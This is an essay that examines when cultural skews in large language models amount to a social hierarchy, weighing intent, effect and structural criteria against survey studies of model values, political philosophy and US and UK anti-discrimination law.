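# When a cultural skew in an AI system counts as a hierarchy: intent, effect and structure as tests

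## What separates a skew, an imbalance and a hierarchy

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people in most countries now use them to write, study and get advice. Their answers on religion, family, authority or sexuality tend to be closer to what people think in some countries than in others, and a model may also have much better information about some places. A measured tendency of this sort is a *cultural skew*.

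An *imbalance* is only a difference in quantity, such as more text in English than in Yoruba, and doesn't imply that one group ranks above another or that anything is wrong. A *hierarchy* is a lasting ordering of groups as higher and lower that affects how others treat or regard them.

People disagree about when a skew counts as a hierarchy. Under the intent criterion, it does only if someone ranked the groups or intended the disadvantage. This resembles disparate treatment in US law, which means treating people worse because of a trait such as race. Under the effect criterion, a skew is a hierarchy if it places unjustified burdens on some groups, whatever anyone intended. This resembles disparate impact, where a neutral rule burdens one protected group more than others without sufficient justification. Under the structural criterion, which draws more on social philosophy than on law, a skew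 is a hierarchy if it comes from an unequal social order and helps to maintain it.

### How a model gets its dispositions

Developers train a language model on a corpus, a body of text collected mostly from the internet. In the first phase, pretraining, the model receives a stretch of this text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, so that the token that actually came next would have had a higher probability. Formally, training lowers the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all tokens xₜ in the corpus. Each token counts once in that sum, so a language with a hundred times as much text contributes a hundred times as many terms and has correspondingly more influence on the weights, unless the developers rebalance the mixture. When a prompt leaves a matter open, the model tends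 to follow the pattern that was common in the corpus, even though nobody wrote opinions into it at this stage.

The quantities are very unequal. *Towards culturally-appropriate AI for health in the majority world* reports an analysis of more than 1,800 training datasets by the Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that traces where such data come from. The vast majority came from Europe and North America, with East Asia next. African and South American creators accounted for fewer than 0.2 per cent. (A count of datasets is not a count of words, so the figure gives only a rough idea of what any one model read.)

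In post-training, developers turn the text predictor into an assistant. People write sample answers, raters choose the better of two answers, and the developers adjust the model towards answers that raters prefer or that follow a set of written rules. *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values* notes that no established principles govern this work and that each company follows its own priorities. A skew can therefore come from at least two sources, the training text and the people and rules that correct the model afterwards.

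### How researchers measure a skew

The most common way to measure a cultural skew is to give a model a questionnaire that pollsters have already used in many countries. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) did this in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* with five of OpenAI's GPT models, the last released in May 2024. They used ten questions from the Integrated Values Surveys, which combine two long-running survey programmes. The questions cover topics such as trust, the importance of God, abortion and respect for authority, and the answers determine a country's place on the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map. One axis of the map runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (tolerance, gender equality, concern for the environment), and the other from traditional to secular values.

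The researchers told each model to answer as an average human being, reworded that instruction in ten ways for all but the oldest model, and averaged the results into a point on the map. The skew is then the set of distances between a model and each country, d = √((x_m − x_c)² + (y_m − y_c)²), where (x_m, y_m) is the model's position and (x_c, y_c) is the country's. Of 107 countries and territories, GPT-4o lay closest to Finland (0.20) and Andorra (0.21) and farthest from Jordan (4.10), Libya (4.00) and Ghana (3.95). All five models leaned towards self-expression. Tao and colleagues named the English prompts, the corpus and the values of a US-based development team as possible causes, but they could not separate these with their study design.

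Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the exercise with 88 countries and twelve models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. They could place ten of the models on the map, and all ten, including the Chinese ones, fell in the self-expression half. The ten models' average position was only 0.39 units from the average GPT position in the earlier study, although noise in the answers exceeded the differences between models in 42 per cent of model-question pairs.

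Half the map is a large area, though, and two of the models in it, GPT-4o-mini and the small Gemma2-2B, are about 6.4 units apart, farther than GPT-4o was from Jordan. The lean along one axis replicates, but the closeness to Finland is a much more fragile result. Nguyen and Ahmad also doubt that the make-up of the training data explains the lean, since models trained heavily on Chinese text share it. They asked every question in English, so they cannot say whether Chinese or Arabic prompts would have changed the models' positions.

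### Three things "accidental" can mean

A natural reply to such findings is that the skew is an accident of the data. "Accident" can mean that nobody intended the skew, that it is random, or that it will correct itself. People often offer evidence that nobody intended the skew, then take reassurance that would be justified only if it were random or would correct itself.

The first claim may well be true. Nothing in the two mapping studies suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted Jordanians to find the answers foreign. But an unintended skew can still follow a pattern. A random skew would be unrelated to the groups' position, so a second draw of the data would be as likely to disadvantage Finns as Ghanaians. *Implicit bias in digital health*, a study of how well models reproduce public attitudes to health, found that the models matched the attitudes of internet users more closely than those of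 people offline. They were also more accurate for well-connected countries than for poorly connected ones, and for people with more education and income. The study treats access to data as the root cause. Its correlations rule out chance but do not by themselves rule out a contribution from post-training, and the pattern could have arisen without anyone intending it.

More recent models show a pattern too. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) put ten personal dilemmas to Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini on behalf of people in ten countries, and scored 840 responses against each country's survey answers. The responses leaned towards individualism by 0.76 points on average, and by 1.85 for Nigeria, whereas random error would have scattered around zero. Responses for Japan leaned the other way (−0.43), apparently because the models relied on a stereotype of traditional Japan that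 the country's present survey answers do not support. The pattern is therefore not simply a pull towards the West.

The results in Tao and colleagues give little reason to expect the skew to fade by itself as models improve. The average distance between model and country was 2.39 for GPT-3, rose to 3.35 for GPT-3.5-turbo, and was 2.42 for GPT-4o, almost where it had started despite four years of rapid progress in capability. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) compared model answers with opinion data from the populations concerned, and they argue that skill across languages does not necessarily bring appropriate cultural representation. Developers might still reduce the skew if they set out to do so.

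### What turns an inequality into a hierarchy

A skew can be patterned and persistent without being a hierarchy, because groups can differ, and people can be unequal, without any group standing above another. *Difference and Inequality* (2020) describes an imaginary society in which ethnicity, religion and musical taste have no connection with income, education or respect. Some people there are rich and others poor, but a person's group doesn't affect their chance of ending up high or low, so the society has no hierarchy of groups.

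Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, has given the best-known account of social hierarchy. In *Challenges to Creating an Egalitarian Society* (2024), she defines it as durable, group-based inequality sustained by institutions such as laws, norms and habits. She distinguishes three kinds by how superiors and inferiors relate to each other. In a hierarchy of command, which she later calls a hierarchy of power, superiors can order inferiors about, restrict them or harm them without having to answer to them. In a hierarchy of esteem, people exalt some groups and hold others in contempt, often through stereotypes of incompetence or hostility. In a hierarchy of standing, third parties give some people's interests more weight than others' when deciding what to do.

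Standing is the easiest of these hierarchies to find around language models. Anderson observes that sellers attend far more to the rich than to the poor because they get more in return. A company that tests its model carefully in the languages of paying customers, and barely at all in others, does so for the same reason, without contempt for anybody. A hierarchy of esteem would require answers that treat a community's speech or customs as signs of stupidity or backwardness. A hierarchy of command is harder to find. Developers have largely unaccountable power over how a model behaves, but that places developers above users. It places one culture above another only if the people who hold the power come overwhelmingly from one culture.

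Anderson also describes a case that falls outside her account. In *Durable Social Hierarchies*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, she imagines an employer who unconsciously favours an applicant for wearing the employer's favourite colour. The choice is arbitrary and may be unjustified, but it has no tendency to establish or reinforce a lasting hierarchy among groups. On her view, a hierarchy can exist even if no individual decision-maker discriminates, intentionally or not. For example, the local financing of public services can neglect a whole group in this way.

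The philosopher Niko Kolodny argues in *The Pecking Order* that each of us has a claim not to stand beneath another person in a social hierarchy. According to Wilson's (2024) review of the book, hierarchy on this account consists of inequalities of power, authority or "regard", which covers respect, courtesy and the willingness to serve someone's interests. Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, lists three conditions for such a hierarchy: the people must interact or belong to a common society, they must be natural persons, and some must rank above others.

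The second of these conditions affects what it can mean to say that a model "ranks cultures". In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* (2025), a set of replies to critics, Kolodny holds that only natural individuals can be inferior or superior to one another. Strictly speaking, then, neither a model nor a culture can be anyone's superior. A claim that a skew is a hierarchy must therefore be about people, such as Jordanian users whom others regard or serve less well than Finnish ones. Kolodny concludes that people can complain of inferiority even under a social framework that no one in particular controls, if it gives others more power, authority or unmerited regard. He imagines a society where drivers sometimes pick up hitchhikers but, out of prejudice, never pick up Black ones. White people there have a power that Black people lack, even though no driver interferes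 with anyone's choices and no single person is the hitchhiker's master.

A language model could plausibly be part of such a framework. The condition of a common society is harder to meet. A student in Amman and a student in Helsinki do not obviously share a society just because they use the same chatbot. The case that they do is much stronger if they compete for the same university places or remote work.

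Anderson and Kolodny also treat time differently. Anderson includes durability in her definition, whereas Kolodny counts brevity among the "tempering factors" that make an inequality of power or regard less objectionable, or not objectionable at all. Other tempering factors are that one can escape the relation, or that it covers only a narrow range of matters, as between teacher and student. Neither definition mentions intent, but this need not bias the discussion against the intent criterion. One can grant that societies contain hierarchies nobody planned and still deny that a piece of software encodes one unless somebody put it there.

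### Describing a hierarchy, acting on it, maintaining it

A hierarchy is *encoded* in a model when it is present in the model's own behavior. Being able to describe a hierarchy is not enough, just as an encyclopedia article on apartheid describes a racial hierarchy without being an instance of one.

Tao and colleagues found that GPT-4o could describe Jordanian values quite well but did not display them by default. When they told it to answer as someone born and living in Jordan, its distance from Jordan's survey answers fell from 4.10 to 0.36. The same instruction backfired for Finland, where the distance grew from 0.20 to 2.43. A model's internal workings can also differ from its output. In *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states*, Jackson, Li and Edelstein (2026) had the small model Gemma 3 4B write 270 introductions to academic articles in the role of British or Chinese authors.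 A simple classifier could tell the two nationalities apart from the model's internal activations with 96.8 per cent accuracy, but the researchers found no significant difference in the full texts. They also call this "encoding", meaning that the information can be recovered. Some trace of nationality was to be expected because the prompts had named it, and a trace does not show that anyone is treated worse.

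A model acts on a hierarchy when its outputs treat people according to their group's place in it. For example, a model that screens job applications might mark down the prose style of a low-status region. A model maintains a hierarchy through the effects of its outputs over time, even if no single output is insulting. If it rewrites everyone's letters in one culture's style, that style becomes the standard, more of it goes online, and the next training corpus contains even more of it.

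Naudts (2024), in *The Digital Faces of Oppression and Domination*, gives a reason to expect such effects. Automated systems apply categories uniformly and at great scale, and their results are easy to store and reuse, so a system that reflects past disadvantage also reinforces it. His argument is conceptual. Tao and colleagues likewise worry that GPT-assisted emails may convey values the sender does not hold, but they did not measure this and call for research on it. There is less direct evidence here for maintenance than for the other two ways a model can carry a hierarchy, although the structural criterion depends most on maintenance.

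### Whether it is a hierarchy, whether it is wrong, and who answers for it

Whether something is a hierarchy and whether it is wrong are separate questions, and much confusion comes from using evidence about one to answer the other. Some hierarchies may be acceptable. Wolff, in *Equality and Hierarchy*, observes that liberal egalitarians commonly defend hierarchies of esteem whose only consequence is praise, and differences of status that serve a justified purpose under genuine equality of opportunity, while hierarchies of groups remain problematic. Anderson's employer with the favourite colour, on the other hand, may do wrong without creating a hierarchy.

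Responsibility is a separate question. A harmful hierarchy may exist without anyone having designed it, and a company may have a duty to repair something it did not cause. Saying that nobody meant it addresses blame, but it shows that there is no hierarchy only if a hierarchy requires intent, and that claim needs its own argument.

### Four test cases

Four simplified cases help to compare the criteria. In each, a developer trains a model whose answers end up closer to the values and knowledge of community A than to those of community B. The measured skew is the same size in all four cases, and only how it came about varies.

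- *Exclusion.* The developer has usable text in B's language and leaves it out, because the people in charge hold that B's speakers matter less.
- *Crawl.* The developer takes the web as found. It contains far more text by A than by B, and nobody at the company forms any view about either community.
- *Filter.* The developer collects text from both communities and runs a quality filter, a program that scores documents and discards the low scorers. The filter's idea of good writing comes from samples of A's prose, so it throws away a larger share of B's. No one wanted this, and perhaps no one has checked.
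- *Free choice.* A and B are equally rich, equally free and equally well connected, and neither has ever ruled or excluded the other. A's members simply like to write online, and B's members prefer to talk.

The skew is the same size in the exclusion and free choice cases, so someone who calls the first a hierarchy and the second a harmless difference must be relying on something other than the measured skew. The crawl and filter cases are harder to judge, and much closer to how developers build models. The crawl case doesn't specify why A has more text on the web, and under some of the criteria the verdict depends on the reason.

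## The view that a hierarchy requires intent

Ranking is normally something that people do. A teacher ranks essays, and a landlord who turns away foreigners ranks tenants. The intent criterion uses this ordinary sense. If nobody at a company compared cultures or wanted any of them to be treated worse, then on this view a model's skew is bad luck for the people it serves badly, but it isn't a hierarchy, because no one has put anyone above anyone else.

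There is also a geometrical reason to require more than a skew. The countries that Tao and colleagues plotted on the cultural map don't all lie on one circle, so no point on the map is equally far from all of them. A model with one set of default answers will therefore always be closer to some countries than to others, whatever its developer does. If closeness alone made a hierarchy, every such model would encode one, and no developer could avoid it. So a hierarchy needs some further condition, though that condition could be an unjustified burden rather than intent.

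### Misfortune and injustice

The economist and philosopher Friedrich Hayek gave the best-known argument that undesigned outcomes are not injustices in *The Mirage of Social Justice* (1976). Writing about incomes, he argued that, strictly speaking, only human conduct can be just or unjust, and that we can apply the words to a state of affairs only if we hold someone responsible for bringing it about or allowing it. Market incomes result from the separate decisions of millions of people, none of whom could foresee who would end up with what. Hayek granted that many of these incomes would be very unjust if somebody had handed them out deliberately, but he held that they were not unjust because nobody had done so.

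The web looks like a case of this kind, since millions of people wrote pages for their own reasons and nobody decided how many should be in Yoruba. The argument is a much weaker defence of the model. In *Rules and Order* (1973), the volume before *The Mirage*, Hayek distinguished orders that grow without a plan from organisations, which someone sets up and directs for a purpose. An AI company is an organisation, and its staff decide what to download, what to discard and which answers to reward. They don't choose every disposition the model has, and some surprise them, so part of the result is undesigned. But Hayek also held that people can be responsible for something because they allowed it to happen, which makes him an awkward authority to cite for the intent criterion.

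Judith Shklar, a political theorist at Harvard, argued in *The Faces of Injustice* (1990) that the line between misfortune and injustice depends on what people are able to prevent, and that the powerful usually decide where it falls. An earthquake is a natural event, but if houses fall because builders broke the rules and officials ignored the violations, the survivors have also suffered an injustice. Shklar called it *passive injustice* when citizens or officials could stop or reduce a harm and let it continue. On her view, a skew that began as an accident can become an injustice once the people who could correct it know about it and do nothing.

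A defender of the intent criterion can accept that, as Shklar shows, tolerating a harm can be wrong, because a developer could be passively unjust to Jordanian users without ranking them below Finns. But her argument weakens the inference from "nobody designed it" to "nobody has a complaint", and people usually bring up intent to make that inference.

### How courts look for a purpose

American courts have spent fifty years working out what it means to disadvantage a group on purpose, and the idea of purpose they developed is useful here. Their rules would not give a student in Amman a claim against OpenAI. The constitutional guarantee of equal protection binds governments, the relevant statutes cover employers or bodies that take federal money, and national origin, the protected trait closest to culture, is not quite the same as culture.

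Applicants to the police force in Washington, D.C. once had to pass a written test of vocabulary and reading. Between 1968 and 1971, 57 per cent of Black applicants failed it, compared with 13 per cent of white applicants. The Supreme Court held in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) that this gap did not by itself violate equal protection. The claimants had to show a discriminatory purpose, and the force's efforts to recruit Black officers were evidence against one. Justice White, writing for the majority, feared that the opposite rule would endanger many tax, welfare and licensing laws, because such laws often burden the poor more, and therefore the average Black citizen. The same worry applies to language models, since almost any decision about data will suit some cultures better than others.

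Officials rarely announce a discriminatory purpose, so courts have to infer it. In *Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corporation* (1977), a Chicago suburb had refused to rezone land for low-cost housing that would have brought in more Black residents. The Supreme Court listed several kinds of relevant evidence: how unequal the effect is, the history behind the decision, the events leading up to it, departures from the usual procedure or standards, and what the decision-makers said at the time. It found no discriminatory purpose, largely because the suburb had zoned the area for single-family houses long before and had followed its normal procedure. One could look for similar evidence at an AI company, such as managers cancelling a planned Arabic evaluation just after seeing bad results, or internal messages describing a language's speakers as not worth the trouble.

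*Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979) contains the strictest definition of intent. Massachusetts ranked military veterans who passed a civil service examination above everyone else who passed. Helen Feeney had the second-highest score for one post, but the state ranked her sixth, behind five male veterans. More than 98 per cent of the state's veterans were men, so the legislators almost certainly foresaw that the law would disadvantage women. The Supreme Court still upheld it, holding that a discriminatory purpose requires more than awareness of consequences. The legislature must have chosen or reaffirmed the policy at least partly "because of" its harm to women, not merely "in spite of" it.

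In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), a Spanish speaker, Martha Sandoval, challenged Alabama's decision to give its driving test only in English after making English its official language. She sued under regulations that barred federally funded bodies from using methods with a discriminatory effect. Five of the nine justices held that private citizens could not sue under those regulations because the underlying statute, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, forbids only intentional discrimination. They did not rule on whether the test was lawful. An English-only test is the same for every applicant, much as a chatbot may give every user the same answer, but it still disadvantages people who read only Spanish.

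British law on direct discrimination doesn't require a motive, but it stops short of an effects test. Birmingham had about 50% more places for boys than for girls at its selective grammar schools, so girls needed higher marks to get in. In *R v Birmingham City Council, ex parte Equal Opportunities Commission* (1989), the House of Lords, then the highest court, found direct discrimination even though the council did not want to disadvantage girls. Lord Goff reasoned that if motive were necessary, an employer could defend himself by showing that he had turned women away to please customers or save money. It was enough that a girl received less favourable treatment because she was a girl. Saving money and pleasing customers are also the most likely reasons for an AI company to neglect a language, so the choice between *Feeney* and *Birmingham* matters here. But the British rule still requires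 different treatment, and a company that gives everyone the same answers doesn't obviously treat people differently.

### The American move towards intent alone

Since April 2025 the US government has been trying to make intent the only test. As a first step, President Trump's executive order *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (White House, 2025) made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The order directed agencies to give enforcement of this liability low priority and withdrew presidential approvals, from 1966 and 1973, of the Justice Department's rules on discriminatory effects.

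The Department of Justice (2025) then deleted those rules from its Title VI regulations, effective 10 December 2025. It took no public comments first, relying on an exception for matters such as grants and loans. After *Sandoval* only federal agencies could enforce the rules, so nobody can now bring an effects claim under them against a body that the Department funds. The practical change may be modest, since the Department describes its own enforcement after 2001 as "minimal and sporadic". The Department of Transportation has made a matching change.

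Credit rules changed in the same way in April 2026, when the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau decided that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not allow effects claims, as Bloomberg Government reported in *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026). Under the final rule, scheduled to take effect 90 days after publication, lenders face claims only where evidence such as emails points to intentional bias. Consumer advocates objected that this would make discrimination much harder to challenge just as lenders hand more credit decisions to AI, and a former Bureau official predicted that courts might reject the rule.

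In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), the Supreme Court voted 6-3 to read a central section of the Voting Rights Act as imposing liability only where circumstances support a strong inference of intentional discrimination. A critic writing for Stanford Law School objects in *Bang, Bang, Bang* that Congress amended this section in 1982 precisely to cover unequal results.

On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, applied the reasoning of *Callais* to employment in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). Title VII is the part of the Civil Rights Act that applies to jobs, and the Supreme Court had read it to cover practices with unequal effects since *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. The Office argues that unequal effects matter only as evidence of likely intent. On its reading, employers need to show only that a practice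 rationally serves a valid business purpose, while claimants must prove that the specific practice caused the gap and that an equally effective alternative would narrow it.

The opinion has changed what federal officials do more than it has changed the law. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, to which the Office addressed the opinion, withdrew two documents nearly 40 years old on 30 June, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). But Congress wrote the procedure for effects claims into Title VII in 1991, and the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that private claims and claims under state law survive. The National Women's Law Center's *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026) argues that the Office cannot make new law and that its opinion contradicts the statute and decades of court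 decisions. Kim and Eisler's *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* (2026) adds that a later administration can overrule such an opinion.

All these measures rest on an argument about incentives, which the Department of Justice sets out most fully. A body that is liable for unequal outcomes has to look for them, and its safest response to finding one is to adjust its decisions by race until the gap closes. It then treats individuals differently because of their race, which is what the law was supposed to prevent. The Office of Legal Counsel's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven's fire department threw out the results of a promotion exam because white candidates had done better, and the Supreme Court held that this discriminated against the candidates who passed. The Department answers the argument that effects tests uncover hidden prejudice by saying that investigators may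 still use data on unequal outcomes as evidence of intent.

The New Haven firefighters are a weak comparison for changes to a language model's training data, because a developer who adds more Yoruba text takes nothing from any particular Finn. The comparison is stronger for corrections that depend on who the user is. A company under pressure to match each country's survey answers might infer users' nationality and adjust its replies, which would mean treating people according to their group, often by stereotype. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* reports overly traditional answers for Japan, which show how that can go wrong. This is a good reason to be careful about remedies, but it has little bearing on whether the original skew was a hierarchy, because a hierarchy can exist even if the obvious remedy for it is harmful.

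### From purpose down to negligence

"Intent" covers several states of mind. The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code (1962), a template for American criminal statutes, distinguishes four. Someone acts with purpose if the result is what they want, and with knowledge if they are practically certain it will follow. They are reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligent if they fail to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. A developer who leaves out Yoruba to keep its speakers at a disadvantage acts with purpose, while one who never thought to test the model in Yoruba is at most negligent.

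OpenAI, for example, acknowledged a cultural skew in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4. Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024) quote the admission in *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*: most of the data for pretraining and for alignment (the part of post-training that shapes the model's behaviour) was in English, and OpenAI had designed and tested its mitigations mostly in English and "with a US-centric point of view". OpenAI warned that these mitigations were likely to make mistakes in other cultural settings, such as classing harmless text as hateful. On a multiple-choice knowledge test that OpenAI also ran in translation, GPT-4 scored 85.5 per cent in English, 78.5 per cent in Swahili and 77.5 per cent in Welsh.

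So OpenAI knew when it released the model that it performed less well in some languages. It was also aware of a risk of errors in other cultural settings, but this would amount to recklessness only if taking the risk was unjustifiable. Nothing in these passages suggests purpose, and some later work is evidence against it. GPT-4o, the model that followed in 2024, had a new tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. It cut a sample of Hindi from 90 tokens to 31, which made the model cheaper to use in Hindi.

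By then a developer could also have predicted much of the skew in values. Kazemi and colleagues asked two GPT models 94 survey questions for 21 country-language pairs, and counted an answer as an error if it missed the national average by half or more. A language's share of the world's websites accounted for 72 per cent of the variation in accuracy for GPT-4-turbo and 44 per cent for GPT-4o. The error threshold is arbitrary, as they acknowledge, and 21 pairs is a small sample. Even so, a company that trains on unadjusted web data has little basis for claiming that it could not have foreseen the skew.

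*Feeney* suggests that a company does not show intent merely by measuring the skew and then carrying on. The Massachusetts legislators knew that their law disadvantaged women and kept it, but the Court still found no discriminatory purpose, because they were trying to reward veterans. A company that keeps relying on English text because it is plentiful and cheap is in the same position, since it accepts the harm to other users as a side effect. To meet the standard in *Feeney*, it would have to carry on partly because it wanted the harm.

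The same body of law leaves some room to infer intent, however. The *Feeney* majority accepted that highly predictable harm can support a suspicion of purpose, though it said that an inference isn't proof. The Office of Legal Counsel, which is critical of effects tests, argues that if an employer refuses another practice that works equally well, costs no more and harms the group less, it is more likely that the employer chose its own practice partly because of the harm.

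Developers seldom have such an alternative without drawbacks. Telling GPT-4o which country to answer for takes almost no effort, but it improved the answers for Jordan and made them worse for Finland. A company could therefore have innocent reasons for not applying the method everywhere. It would be harder to explain refusing the method only where it is known to help and users ask for it.

Some legal scholars think *Feeney* uses the wrong test. Paul Brest argued in *In Defense of the Antidiscrimination Principle* (1976) that decision-makers can discriminate through selective indifference, by caring less about harm to another group than about the same harm to their own. In *Discriminatory Intent and the Taming of Brown* (1989), David Strauss turned this into a test of whether the decision would have been the same if the burden had fallen on the other group. If GPT-4o had been as far from American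 opinion as it was from Jordanian opinion, it is hard to believe that OpenAI would have released it unchanged. The reason might simply be the number of American customers, and *Feeney* and *Birmingham* differ on whether that would excuse the company.

Selective indifference seems the most defensible extension of the intent criterion, because it still concerns how decision-makers weigh people. Extending the criterion to knowledge or negligence is less attractive. If knowledge were enough, a company could avoid the charge of hierarchy by never measuring its models, and a careful developer who published an unflattering result would be worse off than one who didn't look. If negligence were enough, the test would be whether the company took reasonable care to avoid unequal harm, which is a sensible question but close to an effects test.

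### Whose intent counts

Intent is hard to establish at a large developer because decisions are spread across many people. One team collects web pages, another writes the filters, contractors compare answers, and executives decide which markets matter. Each may influence the skew only slightly, and none may know the combined effect of their choices. Kim and Eisler describe a similar difficulty in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), where women alleged bias in pay and promotion across the company. The Supreme Court held that the women could not sue together because leaving decisions to the discretion of thousands of managers was not a uniform enough practice.

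Counting only what the leadership wants would be too generous. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), a case about hostility to an army reservist, the Supreme Court held that an employer can be liable when a biased supervisor sets out to get someone fired, even if a manager without that bias makes the final decision. Something similar could happen in post-training. If raters mark down answers in Nigerian English because they think Nigerians are less educated, their contempt becomes part of the training signal, and it would be odd to say that no intent was involved because the chief executive didn't know about it.

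The people who wrote the corpus pose a harder problem for this view, because some of them openly ranked cultures. If their intent counts whenever it leaves a trace in the weights, then almost every model trained on the web encodes a hierarchy, and the criterion loses the narrowness that made it appealing. A defender could count only the intent of people who had some control over the system. That keeps the criterion narrow, but then a model could faithfully reproduce the judgments of a colonial handbook and still encode no hierarchy, as long as its developers didn't know the book was in the training data.

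The model presumably has no wish to help or harm Jordanians, at least in the sense that matters to these courts. It could still treat people differently "because of" their culture if the phrase describes a cause. The Office of Legal Counsel notes that in Title VII "because of" indicates that the result would not have happened but for the trait. One can test this directly on a model by changing the name or nationality in a job application, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the score changes. Kim and Eisler argue that such tests work better on software than on people, because one can rerun a program under controlled conditions but not a manager's decision. In *Feeney*, "because of" describes a motive. The model cannot discriminate in that sense, and any purpose has to belong to the people who made or used it.

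Even the causal test would miss a good deal of cultural skew. Tao and colleagues gave the models no information about a user when they measured the default answers, so there was no difference in treatment to trace to anyone's nationality. Such a skew is more like Alabama's driving test than Birmingham's school places, and a criterion that looks for unequal treatment will usually miss it, whether or not the criterion also requires a motive.

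### Verdicts on the four cases

The exclusion case is a hierarchy under every version of the criterion, because low regard for B's speakers drives the decision. If the people in charge had left out B's text only because its speakers buy few subscriptions, the exclusion would not be a hierarchy under the strict version based on *Feeney*. It might still be one under Strauss's test if they would have paid for the same text from an equally small group that they cared about.

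On the strict view, the crawl case is not a hierarchy, because nobody at the company formed an opinion about either community. The verdict would be the same if the company later measured the skew and left it uncorrected, though that might be passive injustice in Shklar's sense. The free choice case is not a hierarchy either, and here most people would agree.

The filter case is awkward for the strict view. The designers meant to rank documents, not communities, so on this view the filter encodes no hierarchy, even after someone has found that it discards more of B's text. The verdict would change if the designers kept the filter because they thought B's way of writing inferior, or if they rejected an equally good filter that spared B's text. Otherwise the intent criterion puts the filter case in the same category as free choice, even though B's members preferred to talk in the free-choice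 case, while in the filter case they wrote and a program discarded their work.

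## The view that unequal effects are enough

When a filter discards people's writing, they lose something regardless of what its designers intended. Under the effect criterion, the only question is whether that loss is an unjustified burden.

A thought experiment about hiring software lends this view some support. In *Three lessons for and from algorithmic discrimination*, Frej Klem Thomsen imagines two employers who train the same kind of program to screen job applicants. Both programs rely on traits that correlate with gender, so both turn women away. One employer intended this, and the other did not foresee it. Thomsen argues that the programs discriminate in the same way even though the employers behave differently. Likewise, two language models with identical weights behave alike, so it would be odd if only one of them encoded a hierarchy.

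### How a disparate impact claim works

In the 1950s Duke Power, an electricity company, confined Black workers at a plant in North Carolina to the labour department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any other department. From 1955 it required a high school diploma for the other departments. On the day the Civil Rights Act took effect in 1965, the company added two aptitude tests for employees without a diploma. According to the 1960 census, 34 per cent of white men in the state had a diploma, compared with 18 per cent of Black men. The lower courts found no intention to discriminate. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) the Supreme Court left that finding in place but still ruled unanimously against the company.

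A claimant under Title VII must identify a particular practice, such as the diploma requirement, and show that it causes a disparity between groups. Pointing out that most of the workforce is white isn't enough. The employer can then defend the practice as related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Duke Power failed at this stage because employees without diplomas were already doing the work satisfactorily and the company had never properly studied whether its requirements predicted performance. If the defence succeeds, the claimant can still win if they propose an alternative that serves the same purpose with a smaller disparity and the employer refuses to adopt it. The US government has largely stopped pursuing such claims, but private claimants still can.

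European law has a similar test. A neutral rule that disadvantages one ethnic group is lawful only if it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

Suppose a researcher applies the four steps to a language model and finds that a company's quality filter keeps 60 per cent of English pages and 30 per cent of Swahili pages. The company replies that the filter removes spam and so makes the model more accurate. The researcher then builds a filter from samples of good writing in both languages. It removes just as much spam and keeps 55 per cent of the Swahili pages. If the company keeps using the old filter, it can no longer justify the burden on Swahili speakers.

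### What the four-fifths rule measures

US agencies have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb, to decide whether a disparity is large enough to need explaining. They compare the rates at which two groups pass a selection and treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Chien, Zink and Chen (2025), in *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*, write that the Supreme Court endorsed the rule in *Griggs*, but that can't be right, since the case was decided in 1971 and California first published the rule in October 1972. Their complaint that machine learning researchers often treat the rule as the whole of the law is more convincing.

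Take a hypothetical model that answers 90 per cent of questions correctly in one language and 63 per cent in another. The ratio is 0.63 / 0.90 = 0.70, so the model fails the test. (The rule was meant for hiring, so a correct answer has to stand in for a job offer.)

The result looks different if one counts wrong answers. The model gets 10 per cent wrong in the first language and 37 per cent in the second, 3.7 times as many. Suppose the developer then improves its accuracy to 99 and 80 per cent. The ratio of correct answers rises to 0.81, which passes. Both groups are better off, but speakers of the second language now receive 20 times as many wrong answers as speakers of the first. The rule does not specify which ratio to use.

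The ratio also leaves out most of what matters about a gap. If a system answers nine out of ten questions correctly in one language and six out of ten in another, the ratio is 0.67, but with so few questions the gap could easily be chance. The translated questions may be faulty. A wrong answer about a film matters less than one about a dose of medicine, and speakers of the second language who also know the first can switch to it. The ratio also doesn't show whether the developer had a good reason for the gap.

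GPT-4's score in Swahili was 92% of its score in English, which would easily pass a threshold designed for hiring, but the model made nearly 50% more errors in Swahili. Such a threshold could therefore miss a gap that matters a good deal to people who use the model every day.

### Answering for disparities that others created

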